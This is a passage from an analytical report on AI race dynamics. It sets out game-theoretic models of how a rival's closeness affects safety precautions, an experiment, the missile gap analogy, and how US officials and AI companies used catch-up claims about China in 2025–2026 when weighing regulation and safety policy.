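2. Each team chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution).
3. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level. The highest score wins.
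4. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level. Otherwise it causes a disaster that hurts everyone.

A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the payoff is 1 − e, where e is the team's enmity. At an enmity of 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by D. The leader would like to take every precaution, but a very careful leader is slow, and the follower can overtake it by being less careful. If the leader's safety level is s, the follower has to go just below s − D to win. It compares two payoffs:

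payoff from overtaking = s − D

payoff from staying behind = s × (1 − e)

The follower stays behind as long as s − D ≤ s − se, which simplifies to s ≤ D/e. The leader can therefore stay ahead with a safety level of up to D/e, or with full safety if D ≥ e.

With an enmity of 0.5 and a lead of 0.2, the highest safety level the leader can choose without being overtaken is 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster. At that level, the follower would get 0.2 whether it overtook or stayed behind, so it has nothing to gain from overtaking. If the leader raised its safety level to 0.5, the follower would get 0.3 from overtaking and 0.25 from staying behind, so it would overtake. With a lead of only 0.05, the leader's highest such safety level falls to 0.1, and the chance of disaster rises to 90%.

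In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams know the true capabilities, so the model has to be extended to cover mistaken beliefs. A leader that is 0.2 ahead but believes it is only 0.05 ahead will choose a safety level of 0.1. This raises the chance of disaster from 60% to 90% and gains the leader nothing, because it would have won anyway.

Overestimating a lead does less damage than underestimating it. Suppose a leader is 0.05 ahead but believes it is 0.2 ahead, and so chooses a safety level of 0.4. A follower that knows the true gap can win with a safety level just under 0.35. The leader loses the race, but the chance of disaster is about 65%, compared with 90% if the leader had known how close the follower was. The leader is also better off, with a payoff of about 0.175 instead of 0.1.

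Lower enmity helps as much as a longer lead. If enmity (e) falls from 0.5 to 0.25, a lead of 0.2 allows a safety level of 0.8. Armstrong and colleagues therefore recommend building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) argues that governments have done the opposite and treat safety rules as too great a handicap for a country in a race.

In a race with more than two teams, D is the gap to the second-best team. For a leading American company, that team is usually American, as it was in Stanford's 2026 index, so news that a Chinese model has caught up should change D very little.

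The news could still matter if losing to an American company would bother a Chinese developer more than it would bother another American company. Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity but suggest that a refined model could vary it. The leader would then face a separate limit of D/e for each rival. For example, an American rival that is 0.05 behind with an enmity of 0.2 sets a limit of 0.25. A Chinese rival that is 0.2 behind with an enmity of 1 sets a limit of 0.2, so the more distant rival would constrain the leader more.

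### Can knowing more about rivals raise the risk?

Armstrong and colleagues found, to their surprise, that information about teams' capabilities can make the race more dangerous. They compared teams that know nobody's capability (including their own), teams that know only their own, and teams that know everyone's.

In the first case, two teams each have an even chance of winning. If a team lowers its safety level slightly, it gains a little chance of winning and adds a little risk of disaster. These effects balance when the safety level is μ/(2e), or 1 if that is smaller. A team that knows only its own capability, x, chooses x/(1 + e), again up to a maximum of 1, so weaker teams take more risks. The formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster for two teams:

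| What the teams know | Enmity 1, capabilities up to 2 | Enmity 0.5, capabilities up to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | 33% | 56% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 42% |

When enmity between teams is high, each step towards more information raises the risk. When enmity is lower, teams that know everyone's capability are safer than teams that know only their own. The paper's abstract omits this exception and states that more information increases the danger.

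Letting teams know each other's capabilities is dangerous because the two best teams are often close. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the chance that two teams are within 0.1 of each other is 19%. When teams know only their own capability, the winner takes large risks only if it is weak, which means its rival must be weak too. The chance that both are below 0.1 is 1%.

The safest case, in which developers don't know their own capability, has become less realistic since 2013. Armstrong and colleagues thought it roughly described AI researchers at the time, because nobody knew how hard the problem was or which methods would work. Companies now compare each new model with rival models on the day they release it.

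More teams also make the race riskier in most versions of the model. If no team knows any team's capability, and μ and e are both 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5 when there are two teams and 0.2 when there are five. A catch-up claim could therefore reduce caution by adding a contender, even if the leader's margin stays the same. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a similar result from Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, in which splitting an industry among more firms shifts its resources towards speed.

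### Races that a small lead does not decide

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the team with the highest score always wins. In real research a weaker team sometimes gets lucky. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, replaced the certain win with a probability:

chance that the leader wins = 1 / (1 + exp(−m × d))

Here d is the difference between the two scores, and m is the race's decisiveness, meaning how much a small difference affects the chance of winning. If d is 0.05, the leader wins 52.5% of the time when m is 2, 57% when m is 6 and 99% when m is 100. Arena uses the same kind of curve for its ratings.

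Teams have little reason to give up safety for a small advantage if it barely changes their chance of winning. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that more decisive races are usually more dangerous. They also found that two countries compete less when they learn they are far apart, but cut safety drastically when they learn they are close.

In their simulation, with an enmity of 0.9, full information was riskier than private information when m was above about 6 and safer when m was below that. Their model gives the same results as Armstrong and colleagues' when m is extremely large, so the two papers differ mainly over how often a small lead decides a race.

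Nobody can directly measure how decisive the AI race is (m). Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that governments will think a race more decisive when they expect quick and predictable progress, and give the atomic bomb as an example. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in rival countries were still publishing their results. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, the American government was spending heavily and its scientists had become secretive.

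The same catch-up claim could therefore affect people differently. Someone who thinks the first country to build AI far beyond human ability could dominate the others has a strong reason to cut corners when a rival is close, while someone who expects companies to keep overtaking one another has much less reason to do so. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* traces the first view through American policy debates.

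### What happens when the gap is large?

In these two models, a large lead is mostly good for safety because the leader can take precautions and still stay ahead, while the follower has little reason to take risks. Emery-Xu and colleagues give the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as an example. Argentina and Brazil had the technical ability to build nuclear weapons, but they were so far behind the nuclear powers that joining a race made little sense.

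In other models, a follower may take risks because it is behind. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, from the research organisation GovAI, models two countries that learn over time and decide in each period whether to use a risky technology or wait. If they are only moderately hostile, or the follower is not very capable, the follower waits unless it catches up. A very hostile and fairly capable follower gambles while it is still behind, because that is its best chance of winning. In that case, catching up lowers the shared risk, the opposite of what Armstrong and colleagues' formula suggests.

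A leader can also use a large lead to go faster. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that can change their speed at any time, from a complete pause to full speed. Safety research advances at a constant speed, g, slower than the firms' top speed of 1. Whenever the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety research, a disaster could end both firms' profits. A firm earns more as its own capability grows and less as its rival's does.

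If the risk of disaster is low, it is stable for both firms to race at full speed, however far ahead one of them is. The leader has no reason to use its lead to be more cautious, because more capability still means more profit. If the risk is high, the leader advances a chosen distance beyond safety research, then pauses until either safety research or its rival catches up. At intermediate levels of risk, racing and this kind of pacing are both stable, so the outcome depends heavily on what each firm expects the other to do.

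A close rival doesn't automatically start a race in this model. Two tied firms can both hold back if they are not already too far ahead of safety research. With a constant risk of disaster, both do better by keeping pace with safety research than by racing forever if:

yearly risk of disaster > (1 − g) × yearly profit growth when both race

If racing makes both firms' profits grow by 10% a year and safety research moves at half their top speed, the threshold is a 5% risk a year. Pacing can still fail above that threshold, because a firm that speeds up alone gains from its own progress and also takes profit from its rival.

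Fudenberg and Koh disagree with Armstrong and colleagues about the effect of information. They find that pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities for a while, because a firm can then build a larger lead before its rival responds. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose a safety level once and can't respond to each other. When firms can watch each other and react, accurate information lets each check that the other is still holding back. By the same logic, a false report that a rival has sprinted ahead could end a pause that both firms wanted.

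The size of the gap can also affect whether rivals reach a deal. In *The IAEA Solution*, the leader shares some discoveries and the follower promises in return not to pursue one kind of technology. When the rewards for leading are high, whether such a deal can prevent a race depends on the size of the gap.

### Experiments and simulation games

There is much less evidence on how people behave. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, describe direct evidence as "limited". They paired people recruited online and had each play a company developing a technology. Each round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

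The player who had gone furthest won a prize but might suffer a setback that wiped out their earnings. The chance of a setback grew with the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. A winner in the 90% group who had chosen Unsafe half the time faced a 45% chance of losing everything.

The experiment did not support either of the main predictions that Fernández Domingos and Han had registered in advance. Players were no more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and a separate test of their taste for gambling did not predict their choices. The title's claim about falling behind comes from a later, exploratory analysis of 2,888 decisions by 338 people.

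The clearest result in that analysis was that a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were nearly twice as high if their opponent had just chosen Unsafe. This fits the fear that one competitor's shortcuts spread to others, though the experiment can't show that one choice caused the next.

The result about position is fragile. When both players had just chosen Safe, each extra step of lead cut the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a quarter. That estimate was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). In a simpler version, players who were further ahead were slightly more likely to choose Unsafe. The same was true of players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent. Some of these players may have been using their lead to go faster, or they may have preferred the faster option from the start and got ahead by choosing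 it.

The experiment also differs from the models in ways that matter for catch-up claims. Players always saw the true state of the race, so the experiment did not test mistaken beliefs. Their positions came from their own choices rather than random assignment. A setback hurt only the player who suffered it, whereas in the models a disaster hurts everyone. Fernández Domingos and Han also review older contest experiments, in which people often took more risks when they had little chance of winning, though the results varied with the rules and the players.

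Simulation games are more realistic but offer even less control. In Intelligence Rising, players act as governments and technology companies racing to build AI that would transform society. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons from 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. The companies usually ended up racing each other, and they stressed safety to governments but often gave it low priority internally. Several teams often reached the most advanced AI at the same time, and in some games the losing side used military force to stop the winner from deploying it.

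These findings rest on the recollections of the game's three senior facilitators, whom an outside expert interviewed with a structured method. The facilitators had no games with a rival far behind to use as a comparison. They also run the game partly to raise awareness of catastrophic AI risks, which may have influenced what they remembered. The games make it plausible that people neglect safety under competitive pressure, but don't show how much a rival's closeness contributes.

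### The missile gap

One historical test comes from the late 1950s, when many Americans held the badly wrong belief that the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental ballistic missiles, which can carry nuclear warheads. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged this belief by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". By 1957, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues, the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union could have hundreds of these missiles as early as 1959.

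The Air Force stood to gain from a high estimate, because it would operate the American missiles built in response. Democratic senators Stuart Symington and John F. Kennedy accused the Eisenhower administration of allowing a missile gap, and Kennedy made it a theme of his 1960 presidential campaign.

American satellites began photographing Soviet territory in August 1960. By September 1961 the photographs had helped intelligence agencies cut their estimate of Soviet missile launchers to between 10 and 25. Emery-Xu and colleagues put the actual number that year at four missiles, compared with 40 American ones.

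By 1965 the United States had more than 1,000 missiles. Emery-Xu and colleagues treat the build-up as a result of the false belief, and the belief probably did help to start it. But the United States added about 960 of those missiles after officials learned that the belief was false. Either they had other reasons to want a large force, or the programme was hard to stop once it had started.

Emery-Xu and colleagues sort the missile race and three other cases by what each side knew and how large the gap was:

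| Information | Small gap | Large gap |
|---|---|---|
| Private | South Africa's nuclear programme: low risk | Missile race: high risk |
| Public | Space race: high risk | Non-Proliferation Treaty: low risk |

The pattern matches the model, but the cases were chosen to illustrate it, and there is only one in each category. South Africa's secret programme is an odd example of a close race, since the technology leaders were the two superpowers.

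The missile gap is also better evidence about spending than about carelessness. The space race comes closer to showing haste. After Sputnik, Eisenhower gave new priority to an American satellite project that had been delayed. A launch failed in December 1957, and the first success came the following month. Rushing may have caused the failure, but early rockets often failed.

The atomic bomb project involved a risk to everyone, as in the models. Edward Teller, a physicist on the project, feared in 1942 that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. His colleagues calculated that this was very unlikely, but some worry remained until the first test in July 1945. Fear of a German bomb had driven the project, and Albert Einstein later said that he would have done nothing for it if he had known that Germany would fail. But Germany had surrendered two months before the test, so the decision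 to go ahead with it must have had other causes.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

During the missile gap, the United States spent heavily because Americans wrongly thought they were far behind. In AI, they mostly hear that their lead is shrinking. Armstrong and colleagues' formula applies to this second situation, in which a leader gives up safety to stay ahead. The missile gap therefore provides little evidence about how leaders behave.

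As *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* points out, AI also "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles". Satellite photographs settled most of the argument about missiles in 1961, but no single measurement could do the same for AI. Careful testers have disagreed by months about how far the same Chinese model lagged, and outsiders may never have seen companies' strongest models.

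However, a false claim about an open-weight model may not last as long. The Soviet Union could hide its missile sites, and belief in the missile gap lasted about four years. By contrast, CAISI published its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro within weeks of the model's release.

Another difference is that the American government decided how many missiles to build, while private companies decide how long to test an AI model before releasing it. Those companies have to worry about American competitors as well as Chinese ones.

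AI developers can also learn from a rival's product in a way that missile builders could not. A Chinese developer, for example, can distil an American model once it is on sale. A leader that cuts corners to release a better model sooner may therefore give its follower better material to learn from, so the lead it gains may be short. Armstrong and colleagues' race model leaves this out because it fixes each team's capability before the race begins.

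## Did catch-up claims weaken AI regulation and safety spending?

In most models of an AI race, a leader who learns that a rival is close has a reason to give up some safety. Since January 2025, American politicians and AI companies have cited competition when they wanted lighter rules or looser safeguards. The politicians nearly always meant competition with China, while the companies usually meant any competitor, including the American companies that were their closest rivals.

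### Arguments in Washington

Vice President JD Vance spoke at an AI summit in Paris on 11 February 2025, three weeks after DeepSeek released R1. In a passage that Abiri quotes, he warned that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry". He also accused authoritarian regimes, meaning mainly China, of stealing AI and using it to strengthen their armed forces. But he said that the United States led in AI and meant to keep its lead, and he did not claim that China was close. He aimed much of the speech at European rules.

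The argument about China was more prominent in the fight over state AI laws. On 22 May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Supporters of the ban warned that the United States would otherwise lose the AI race to China. The vote is weak evidence of how many members agreed with them, because the ban was a short clause in a huge bill on taxes and spending. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican who voted for the bill, later said she hadn't known the ban was in it.

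On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. Officials from both parties had wanted states to keep their laws on matters such as children's safety and the imitation of musicians' voices. President Trump tried another route in December, with an executive order that described a race with "adversaries" and told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself.

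The White House titled its July 2025 AI Action Plan "Winning the Race", again with China as the rival. The plan told agencies to remove rules that slowed AI down and to consider a state's AI laws when awarding some federal money. It also called for research into how models work and for government tests of the strongest models' security risks, so it added some oversight but removed more. Its argument rested on American dominance and did not depend on how close Chinese models were.

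David Sacks used the size of the gap as a reason to hurry. 80,000 Hours quotes him as saying that the United States was "only six to nine months ahead of China. So really, every month counts." After Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, he called the model proof that regulation and bans on data centres are "how you lose the AI race", according to the newsletter Debate Arguments. His estimate of the gap was sound, but his push in office to loosen restrictions on Nvidia's sales abroad is hard to reconcile with wanting to protect every month of the lead. The New York Times found that he held stakes in 449 AI-related companies while he shaped AI policy. Sacks says ethics officials approved this.

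### What the companies changed

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave the most direct response to R1 on 27 January 2025, when he welcomed the new competitor and wrote that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". OpenAI released o3-mini four days later, but Altman had already said on 17 January that it was about two weeks away. His post shows that a Chinese rival made OpenAI want to move faster, but not that OpenAI did less testing.

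In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets out how it tests models for dangerous abilities and what safeguards it then requires. The new version lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another leading developer, from any country, releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. A rival that caught up but had comparable safeguards would not trigger the provision. Anthropic had included a similar exception in its own policy in October 2024, three months before DeepSeek released R1, so the idea did not come from DeepSeek.

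A few days before OpenAI's revision, the Financial Times reported that the company was giving staff and outside testers only days for safety checks that had once taken months. Some had less than a week to test o3, while one person had been given six months to test GPT-4. People familiar with the matter blamed competitive pressure, and the newspaper named Meta, Google and xAI, all American companies, as rivals. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the work faster. In July 2024, before DeepSeek was well known, The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed GPT-4o's safety tests into a single week to meet its launch date.

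Anthropic's policy of February 2026 comes closest to the race models because it makes the company's actions depend on the size of its lead. Anthropic had previously promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new policy, according to Semafor, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. That competitor could be Chinese, but an American one would usually be closer. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei wrote in November 2026 that the leading American companies usually stay within a few months of one another and seldom lead Chinese models by more than six to 12 months.

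Amodei gave those figures to show how much a voluntary delay cuts into a company's lead. Anthropic had postponed the first training stage of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (getting models to do what people intend). Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead over an American company, but only 11% to 23% of a six-to-12-month lead over a Chinese one. Anthropic delayed anyway, so a company can still be cautious when a rival is close.

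| Date | Case | Rival meant | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Vance's Paris speech | Authoritarian states, mainly China | No rule changed directly |
| April 2025 | OpenAI's provision on adjusting safeguards | Any developer of a risky system | Option to relax safeguards |
| April 2025 | Reports of shorter testing at OpenAI | Meta, Google and xAI | Days instead of months for some tests |
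| May to July 2025 | Ten-year ban on state AI laws | China | Passed the House, removed by the Senate |
| July 2025 | "Winning the Race" plan | China | Lighter federal rules, some new testing |
| February 2026 | Anthropic's revised policy | Any competitor, in practice mostly American | Weaker promise to pause |

### Safety spending and staffing

The leading American AI companies do not regularly publish what they spend on safety or how many people work on it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that Anthropic has always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to the risks of AI, but gives no number.

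The best-known figure for AI safety spending comes from a July 2023 pledge by OpenAI to give 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on how to control AI smarter than people. Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team had never received that much, and OpenAI dissolved the team the same month. Jan Leike, who had led it with Ilya Sutskever, wrote as he left that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". These events all happened at least eight months before DeepSeek released R1.

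Public figures are too sparse to show whether DeepSeek's R1 changed safety spending. Outsiders would need each company's figures from before and after the model's release in January 2025, and they would have to decide what to count. If a company grew from 1,000 employees to 3,000 while its safety staff grew from 100 to 200, its safety staff would have doubled but fallen from 10% to under 7% of the workforce. Even a clear fall would be hard to attribute to R1, because every company learned of the model at about the same time, leaving no unaffected company for comparison.

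In June 2025, the Commerce Department dropped "safety" from the name of the government's AI testing body, changing it from the US AI Safety Institute to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that national security had too often been used as a pretext for regulation. The department also assigned the center to assess foreign models, so alarm about DeepSeek may even have helped protect CAISI's budget.

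### How far can a leader slow down?

By September 2026 several AI executives were asking for more regulation. Amodei proposed pacing, or deliberately slowing frontier development so that safety work can keep up. Under his three-step plan, companies would let outside evaluators work inside them with employee-like access, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on unchecked progress, and democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

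China limits the second step. In a passage that Zilan Qian of GovAI quotes, Amodei wrote that pacing within democracies "will be limited by the lead that US companies have" over authoritarian countries, because Chinese projects would pull ahead if they slowed by more than that. He therefore wants to keep the lead as large as possible through chip controls and action against distillation. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* objects that he asks the United States to slow down and widen its lead at the same time. Both are possible if the controls slow China more, but the controls also give Beijing a reason to refuse the third step. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to curb China's AI. Trump also rejected a slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins".

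Amodei's limit assumes that China would keep its speed if the United States slowed down. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* disputes this. Chinese developers save effort by following American companies closely, distilling their models, copying their proven methods and training on similar data. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind without these advantages. If American companies held each new model back for another six months, Chinese developers would have nothing newer to learn from, and the gap might barely change. But a limit on American computing power would shrink the lead, and a Chinese developer that had stolen a model's weights would not have to wait for its release.

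Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, also thinks the United States can slow down without falling behind, because its main advantage is computing power. He estimates that the United States has nine times as much as China, and that a leading American company has about 3.5 times as much as a Chinese counterpart. At equal capability, he estimates, 3.5 times the computing power makes research only about 1.9 times as fast, because researchers can't split all of their work into parts that run at once. An American company could then match its rival's research speed with about 29% of its own computing power (1 ÷ 3.5) and use much of the rest for safety. His argument depends on the chip controls holding. It would be stronger if the national advantage were 16 to one, as 80,000 Hours estimates.

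Amodei still opposes a full pause. In November he asked Congress for a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a powerful new model to help build the next one. He wrote that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it, and asks which capabilities China would have to lead on, by how much and for how long.

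### Would any lead be enough?

Qian thinks Americans would not feel safe enough to slow down no matter how far ahead they were. On a trip to Washington, she heard several people say the United States should get further ahead before pacing itself. When she asked how far would be enough, nobody seemed to have a clear answer. Benchmarks had put China months behind all year, yet people kept saying it was about to catch up. She traces this to six perceptions of Chinese advantage, three about what goes into building AI and three about how people use it.

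The perception about talent draws on well-known researchers who returned from the United States, such as Moonshot's chief executive, Yang Zhilin. But there is evidence that most Chinese-origin researchers stay in America, and Qian points out that they made up 35.7% of the top AI researchers there in 2025. Chinese laboratories pay roughly an eighth as much as American ones, and at the end of 2025 DeepSeek had a twentieth of Anthropic's staff. The staffing figure can support either side, because a company that stays within months of the frontier with so few people may not need many more.

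The second perception is based on China's electricity generation, which is about twice that of the United States. Qian points to the shortage of advanced chips and to industry, which uses almost two-thirds of China's electricity. She adds that China has less electricity per person, but that matters little for a data centre.

Chinese and American developers learn from much the same web pages, which undercuts the third perception, that surveillance and a closed internet give China more data. Chinese makes up only about 1.1% of web content, and platforms such as WeChat keep outside collectors away. The raw text used in pretraining also matters less than it did. Qian cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that pretraining will fall from 67% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined computing power in early 2024 to a projected 7% by late 2026, while post-training rises from 5% to 55%. Post-training needs specialised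 data, which Chinese developers still buy.

The other three perceptions are that China is better at selling AI, at getting people to use its open-weight models and at spreading AI through its economy. In this view, a slowdown would take away the only advantage the United States has. Qian objects that people who argue this way often mistake stated ambitions for achievements and generalize from a few examples.

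The evidence for China's commercial success is the weakest of the three. China's six leading AI companies together earn about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to 80,000 Hours. The evidence for its open-weight models is stronger. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* reports more than 700 million downloads of Alibaba's Qwen models, and Stanford HAI calls Chinese open-weight models "unavoidable" in global competition. But downloads overstate use, because one developer can download a model many times.

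Parrack defines pacing as slower research while companies continue to deploy AI, so American hospitals and factories could keep adopting existing models. The possibility that China will also spread AI through its economy faster is therefore a poor reason to reject pacing.

Qian's evidence that no lead would be enough comes mostly from conversations and the general direction of policy. Anthropic did name a lead of 12 to 24 months, but it has not said how much it would slow down once the country had that lead. Qian also treats the anxiety as largely psychological, although it can follow from a belief about the technology. If AI soon does most of the work of improving AI, a small lead could keep growing, and a cautious government might reasonably want every month it could get.

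### Did Americans invent the race?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at the University of Cambridge, argues in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that the AI race between the US and China is largely an American construction. He says American companies and policy advocates promoted the idea of a contest to build AI far beyond human ability, with little evidence that China was taking part. The chronology supports him, since a commission that advises Congress recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to build AI that matches humans at most tasks in 2024, before R1. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites this recommendation.

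One objection is that Chinese companies have similar goals. Amadori and colleagues cite a report in their notes that Alibaba's chief executive had made human-level AI the company's main objective. A company's goal is not a national programme, but a Chinese company could still build something dangerous without one. A second objection is that the stakes could be high enough to justify a race even if Americans started it. The strongest version of this objection assumes that AI will speed up AI research and that the leader can then keep its advantage indefinitely. Ó hÉigeartaigh accepts that this may become true at some point, so he and the other side disagree partly about timing.

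Abiri, a law professor at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, sees the same reasoning in both countries. He calls it the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the race. He argues that it rests on three mistaken assumptions:

1. A burst of speed gives a country a lasting lead.
2. Regulation slows innovation a lot.
3. Racing ahead without safeguards makes a country more secure.

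Abiri disputes the first by citing Stanford's finding that the gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. He uses a catch-up claim to argue for regulation, the opposite of what Sacks does. Percentage gaps in Arena ratings mean little, but a six-month lag would support his point nearly as well, because a country that repeals a safety law may go without it for years. The best reply is again that AI could start to improve itself, and a six-month lead might then last.

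His second argument is the weakest. He notes that much of the research on whether regulation slows innovation is about environmental rules, and one review he cites found generally small effects on competitiveness. That finding may apply to rules that make AI companies publish their safety tests, but it can't apply to Amodei's waiting period, which is meant to slow companies down.

Abiri argues that looser rules would make it easier for hostile groups to get help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, whichever country leads in AI. Supporters of deregulation can reply that American rules do not bind Chinese developers, whose open-weight models anyone can download. But China also regulates AI. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment said in ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* that Chinese companies held some models back for three to six months in 2023 while regulators wrote rules and approved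 the first releases. Most of the testing Beijing now requires concerns political content, so it gives little protection against cyberattacks, but the 2023 delays show that China's government has been willing to hold back its own companies.

### Competition at home, lobbying and a new president

The largest early change in federal AI policy came too soon for DeepSeek to have caused it. Trump revoked Biden's 2023 AI safety order on 20 January 2025, the day DeepSeek released R1 and a week before the panic. The order had required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. Republicans had promised in their July 2024 platform to repeal it.

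Competition among American companies explains OpenAI's shorter testing better than competition with China does, since the rivals the Financial Times named were American. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, blames a few lightly regulated companies competing for market share and investors' money. That pressure would exist without any Chinese competitor, and it gives companies a reason to want laws that bind them all. Amodei's proposed waiting period would bind the American ones.

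Lobbying is harder to separate from catch-up claims, because lobbyists used them. OpenAI cited DeepSeek in its March 2025 letter asking for relief from state AI laws, though it would probably have asked anyway. The catch-up claim may have made officials more willing to listen, but nobody can observe how they would have answered if DeepSeek had not released R1.

Regulation also grew in some places after R1. California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a strict AI safety bill in September 2024, four months before DeepSeek became famous. A year later he signed a milder law that requires large developers to publish their safety policies and report serious incidents.

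The Trump administration became stricter in 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos model showed how well AI could hack. Dean Ball, quoted by ChinaTalk, described the result as a "de facto involuntary licensing pre-approval regime" for frontier models, and the government took Anthropic's Fable offline. Officials were willing to delay an American company when they feared what its model could do, even though Chinese models were only about half a year behind and the delay gave their developers time to catch up.

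## Did exaggerated catch-up claims distort American decisions in 2025?

An exaggerated claim distorts a decision only if officials believe it, the evidence they have at the time contradicts it, and they would have decided differently without it. Four decisions from 2025 are worth testing this way: Stargate, a private data-centre project that President Trump announced at the White House; his administration's withdrawal of the AI Diffusion Rule; its decision to allow sales of Nvidia's H20 chip in China again; and its approval of the more powerful H200.

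### What officials believed about models

On 27 January 2025, the day Nvidia's shares fell 17%, Trump told House Republicans that DeepSeek's release should be "a wake-up call for our industries". The rest of the passage is much calmer, and he does not seem to have thought that China had caught up (Daily Compilation of Presidential Documents, 2025). He talked mainly about cost, calling a cheaper method "a positive" because American companies could use it too, and warned that nobody really knew whether the claim was true. He also said that Americans were always first with the ideas.

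The next day David Sacks, his AI adviser, called R1 comparable to OpenAI's o1 and put the American lead at three to six months, according to Fox News' *China is 'hot on our heels' in AI race*. He said o1 had come out four months earlier, which fits the preview that OpenAI released in September 2024, but DeepSeek compared R1 with the full version, released in December. In June he again put the lead at "maybe" three to six months, Alper reported for Reuters. The White House then clarified that he meant models, and that Chinese chips were one to two years behind, according to TrendForce's *China Just 3-6 Months Behind US in AI Models*.

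Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, avoided putting a number on the US lead. The Washington Examiner's *Trump science director says US 'dominating' China in AI battle* (2025) reported that he told an audience in May "We are No. 1" in chips, models and applications. The Star's *White House adviser calls for US to defend its AI lead* (2025) reported that he told a Senate subcommittee in September that a "comfortable" lead in 2020 had begun to "close significantly" by 2024. These statements are consistent, since a country can be first while its lead shrinks. But his dates run from the end of Trump's first term to the end of Biden's, which makes the account convenient for the Trump administration. Kratsios (2026) repeated it almost word for word to a House committee in January 2026.

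Howard Lutnick's explanation of R1 ruled out the possibility that China had caught up honestly. At his confirmation hearing for commerce secretary on 29 January, he said that Nvidia chips drove DeepSeek's model and that the Chinese had "found their ways around" the rules, according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick Vows Stronger Curbs, Saying DeepSeek Isn’t ‘Above Board’* (2025). The Washington Times (2025) quoted him as also accusing them of stealing American intellectual property. He promised to enforce the restrictions rigorously.

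Many in Congress also took DeepSeek as a reason for tighter controls. Senators Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, called DeepSeek "an export control failure" and blamed the Commerce Department for giving in to lobbyists (Warren and Hawley). Tim Fist, of the Institute for Progress, told a House committee that the Sputnik comparison was misleading because DeepSeek's most impressive advances matched American models from mid-2024, about eight months behind the state of the art. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission had already recommended a Manhattan Project for AI in 2024, so its alarm did not depend on R1.

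### What officials believed about chips and adoption

Sacks thought the lead in chips was longer. In June he told Bloomberg Television that China was at most two years behind in chip design, and that the US should worry about how fast Huawei was moving, according to The Japan Times. On 20 June he said Nvidia was one and a half to two years ahead of Huawei, but that Americans had to "remain paranoid" (Fox Business' *Trump's top tech expert warns US can't get complacent in AI competition* (2025)).

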